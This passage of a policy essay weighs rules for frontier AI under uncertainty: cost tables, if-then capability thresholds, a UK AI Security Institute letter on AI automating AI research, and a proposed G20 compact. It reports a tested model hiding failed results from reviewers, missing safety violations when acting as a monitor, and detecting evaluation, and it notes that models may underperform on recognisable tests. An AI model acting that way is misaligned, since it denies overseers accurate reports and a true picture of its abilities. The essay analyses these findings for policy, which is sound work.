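This assumes that the government still adopts the rule after a disaster, to prevent another. Waiting leads to a smaller loss than acting now only if 2 + 20*d* is less than 10, so *d* must be below 0.4.

A third option is a temporary rule. Suppose it costs 3 and gives full protection until the results are in. The government then pays for the permanent rule only if it needs it, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. This is always better than adopting the permanent rule now, and it is better than waiting when *d* is above 0.15. The temporary rule is valuable because the government can drop it, so it is worth much less if rules tend to stay in force after the reason for them has gone.

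The answer depends heavily on the numbers. The table fixes the cost of the permanent rule at 10 and that of the temporary rule at 3, and varies the other numbers.

| Probability that the risk is real | Loss | Waiting beats acting now if *d* is | Temporary rule beats waiting if *d* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | anything | above 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 100 | below 0.4 | above 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | below 0.1 | above 0.06 |
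| 0.2 | 1,000 | below 0.04 | above 0.015 |

For frontier AI, nobody knows the probability, the size of the loss or *d*. Experts disagree widely about the first two, and *d* depends on how fast AI improves and how long the study takes. Nobody knows whether a proposed rule would completely prevent the harm. The cost of the rule's paperwork is easier to estimate, because companies can say how many people they would need to do it. The cost of delaying a useful product is much harder to work out.

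The least realistic assumption is probably that a study will settle the matter. If the study misses a real risk 20% of the time and the government then lets the temporary rule lapse, the expected cost of using a temporary rule rises from 5 to 8.6, because there is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of an unprevented disaster. If the study misses a real risk more than about 28% of the time, adopting the permanent rule at once has the lowest expected cost of the three options whenever *d* is large. Tests of AI models often miss things, so a government should not let a temporary rule expire just because one study found nothing.

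Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise. Casper and colleagues quote their view that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because no past data exist to check the estimate against. The 0.2 is indeed a guess, but a government that declines to write down a number still has to decide what to do. If it could prevent a loss of 100 at a cost of 10 and decides never to do so, it is acting as though the probability were below 0.1. The table at least lets people who disagree see whether their disagreement affects the decision. Two ministers who put the probability at 0.2 and 0.5 should both choose the temporary rule if they think *d* is about 0.3.

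### Rules that set a response in advance

Some policies avoid guessing how likely models are to gain a dangerous capability by setting rules of the form "if a model can do X, then the developer must have safeguard Y". For example, if a model helps novices complete a key step in making a pathogen, its developer must screen every request about biology and protect the model's weights against theft.

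These if-then rules appeal to people who disagree about what AI models will be able to do. Someone who thinks models will never gain the capability that triggers a rule expects it to impose almost no burden, and someone who expects that capability next year gets the safeguard in time. Legislators can also debate the response calmly, before any company has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

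Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. Ideally it would be based on a model's dangerous abilities, but that requires good tests. Governments have therefore mostly used the computing power used in training, which developers know before they start and find fairly hard to hide. The EU and California both set thresholds this way, with different figures. Computing power is a crude measure because a smaller model can be more dangerous if its developer trains it for a harmful purpose, and because much recent progress has come from techniques applied after the main training run.

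Casper and colleagues defend using computing thresholds for process rules, because a mistake only makes a few companies fill in unnecessary forms. They say there may be no better measure until governments can evaluate systems well themselves. They would want a more careful analysis of costs and benefits before using a threshold to decide which models a company may release. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing a measure, which could be the number of users instead of computing power. They also want a way to update the threshold and to replace the measure itself when it stops working.

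A capability threshold has to be low enough to allow for delays in testing and in building safeguards. Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. The developer tests every six months and needs another six to build the safeguard. If the threshold is 40 hours, the model could cross it the day after a test, and the safeguard would be ready about a year later, when the model could complete 320-hour tasks after three doublings. For the safeguard to be ready in time, the threshold has to be 40 ÷ 8 = 5 hours. If skilled users can get the model to complete tasks twice as long as the testers can, the threshold should be 2.5 hours.

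Companies will complain that a rule with such a low threshold is absurdly strict, because the model still looks harmless at that point. But if the government waits until the model looks dangerous, the safeguard will come too late.

Developers can also cross a threshold without noticing. They may test only the version they plan to release, while their own staff already use a stronger one. Better tools may raise an old model's abilities without any new training. A model may score below its ability on tests it can distinguish from ordinary use. The threshold may also be worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed it. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the company's July models had plausibly already passed.

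An if-then rule therefore needs a third part to cover inconclusive test results. The cautious version requires the safeguard unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Several companies took this approach voluntarily in 2025 for biological and chemical weapons risks. It puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is best placed to reduce it, but the company will sometimes pay for safeguards that were not needed.

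Another limit of if-then rules is that they work only if safeguard Y exists. If nobody knows how to build it, the rule amounts to a ban on going past X, and governments should say so when they adopt it.

### AISI's letter on AI that builds AI

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about companies using AI to develop AI. His office published it the following afternoon, about ten minutes after announcing his call for an international response, so outside experts had no chance to examine the advice before the government acted on it.

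The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. The primer calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation". If the process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to measure them or develop safeguards. The primer also says there are reasons progress could slow down.

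Three different kinds of claim support the government's response, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The first kind is measurement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found it hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, rising to 51% when it could also read the raw reasoning (chain of thought). The second figure is more worrying because developers hope that reading a model's reasoning will make it easier to supervise. Here the extra information seems to have made the checking worse, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. The model suspected that somebody was examining it in 85% of runs, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

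These results are directly relevant to whether companies can use one AI system to supervise another, but they do not measure how fast AI research is speeding up.

The government depends on AI companies for figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody has independently audited either figure. OpenAI's figure measures how much the agents ran, not what they achieved, and depends on the price the company puts on their time. Anthropic's depends on what counts as AI "leading" a piece of work.

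Even an accurate share doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then takes 1 − *s* of the original time, so research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast at 26%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The share rose quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments have to wait for computers. It could also be larger if AI lets researchers try work they would not have attempted before.

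The third kind of claim is judgement. Faisal quotes the letter as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods. These are expert summaries of the research, and a company that had a reliable method could refute the "no known methods" claim by publishing it. The letter's forecast is much less certain. De Zoete and Burnikell believe that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them, but say that they "remain highly uncertain".

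Public statements left out some of that uncertainty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that it looks as though "we could be approaching" a moment when AI development needs little or no human involvement. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he told MPs that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". A politician who wants other countries to act has obvious reasons to speak more firmly than his advisers. But if progress slows for a year, critics will hold his firmer claims against the scientists too.

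### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

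The second and third guardrails are process rules and closely match several items on Casper and colleagues' list. Governments could adopt them on present evidence because they would be useful whether or not AI is about to improve itself. Like the temporary rule in the example, they are fairly cheap and easy to change, although reporting alone would not give full protection.

The first guardrail is harder because it requires a result that, according to AISI's own directors, nobody knows how to guarantee. Governments could sign it as an aspiration, but a company could not comply with it as a rule. To turn it into policy, governments would have to say what should happen when a developer cannot show that it controls a system. The developer could delay the system, keep it away from AI research, or carry on with closer monitoring. The announcement does not specify which.

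It also doesn't include any new duty on AI companies in Britain. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with evaluating their models, so access to the models still depends on the companies' goodwill. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The same announcement is much firmer about cybersecurity. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. The government plans to pass a bill that makes providers of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. Ministers are ready to legislate against cyberattacks because they have already done harm, but they ask AI developers only for voluntary help with a harm that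 might happen. This fits the pattern Casper and colleagues describe. The difference is partly reasonable, because better cyber defences are worth the money even if they only stop ordinary criminals. It is much harder to justify for incident reports, which the government could also require from AI developers at little cost.

AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December. To be useful for self-improving AI, the standards will need to specify what companies should measure. Experts have already been working on that question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a July 2025 workshop to set out what specialists disagree about and which new evidence could help settle it. Measuring the share of work that AI leads is useful, but governments also need to know whether research is getting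 faster. Developers could test this by giving similar research problems to teams with and without AI agents every few months and letting outsiders check the results. A government could then decide in advance which results would trigger a response. If the teams with agents finished five times as fast, for example, the developer might have to let independent experts test its oversight before using the next model for research.
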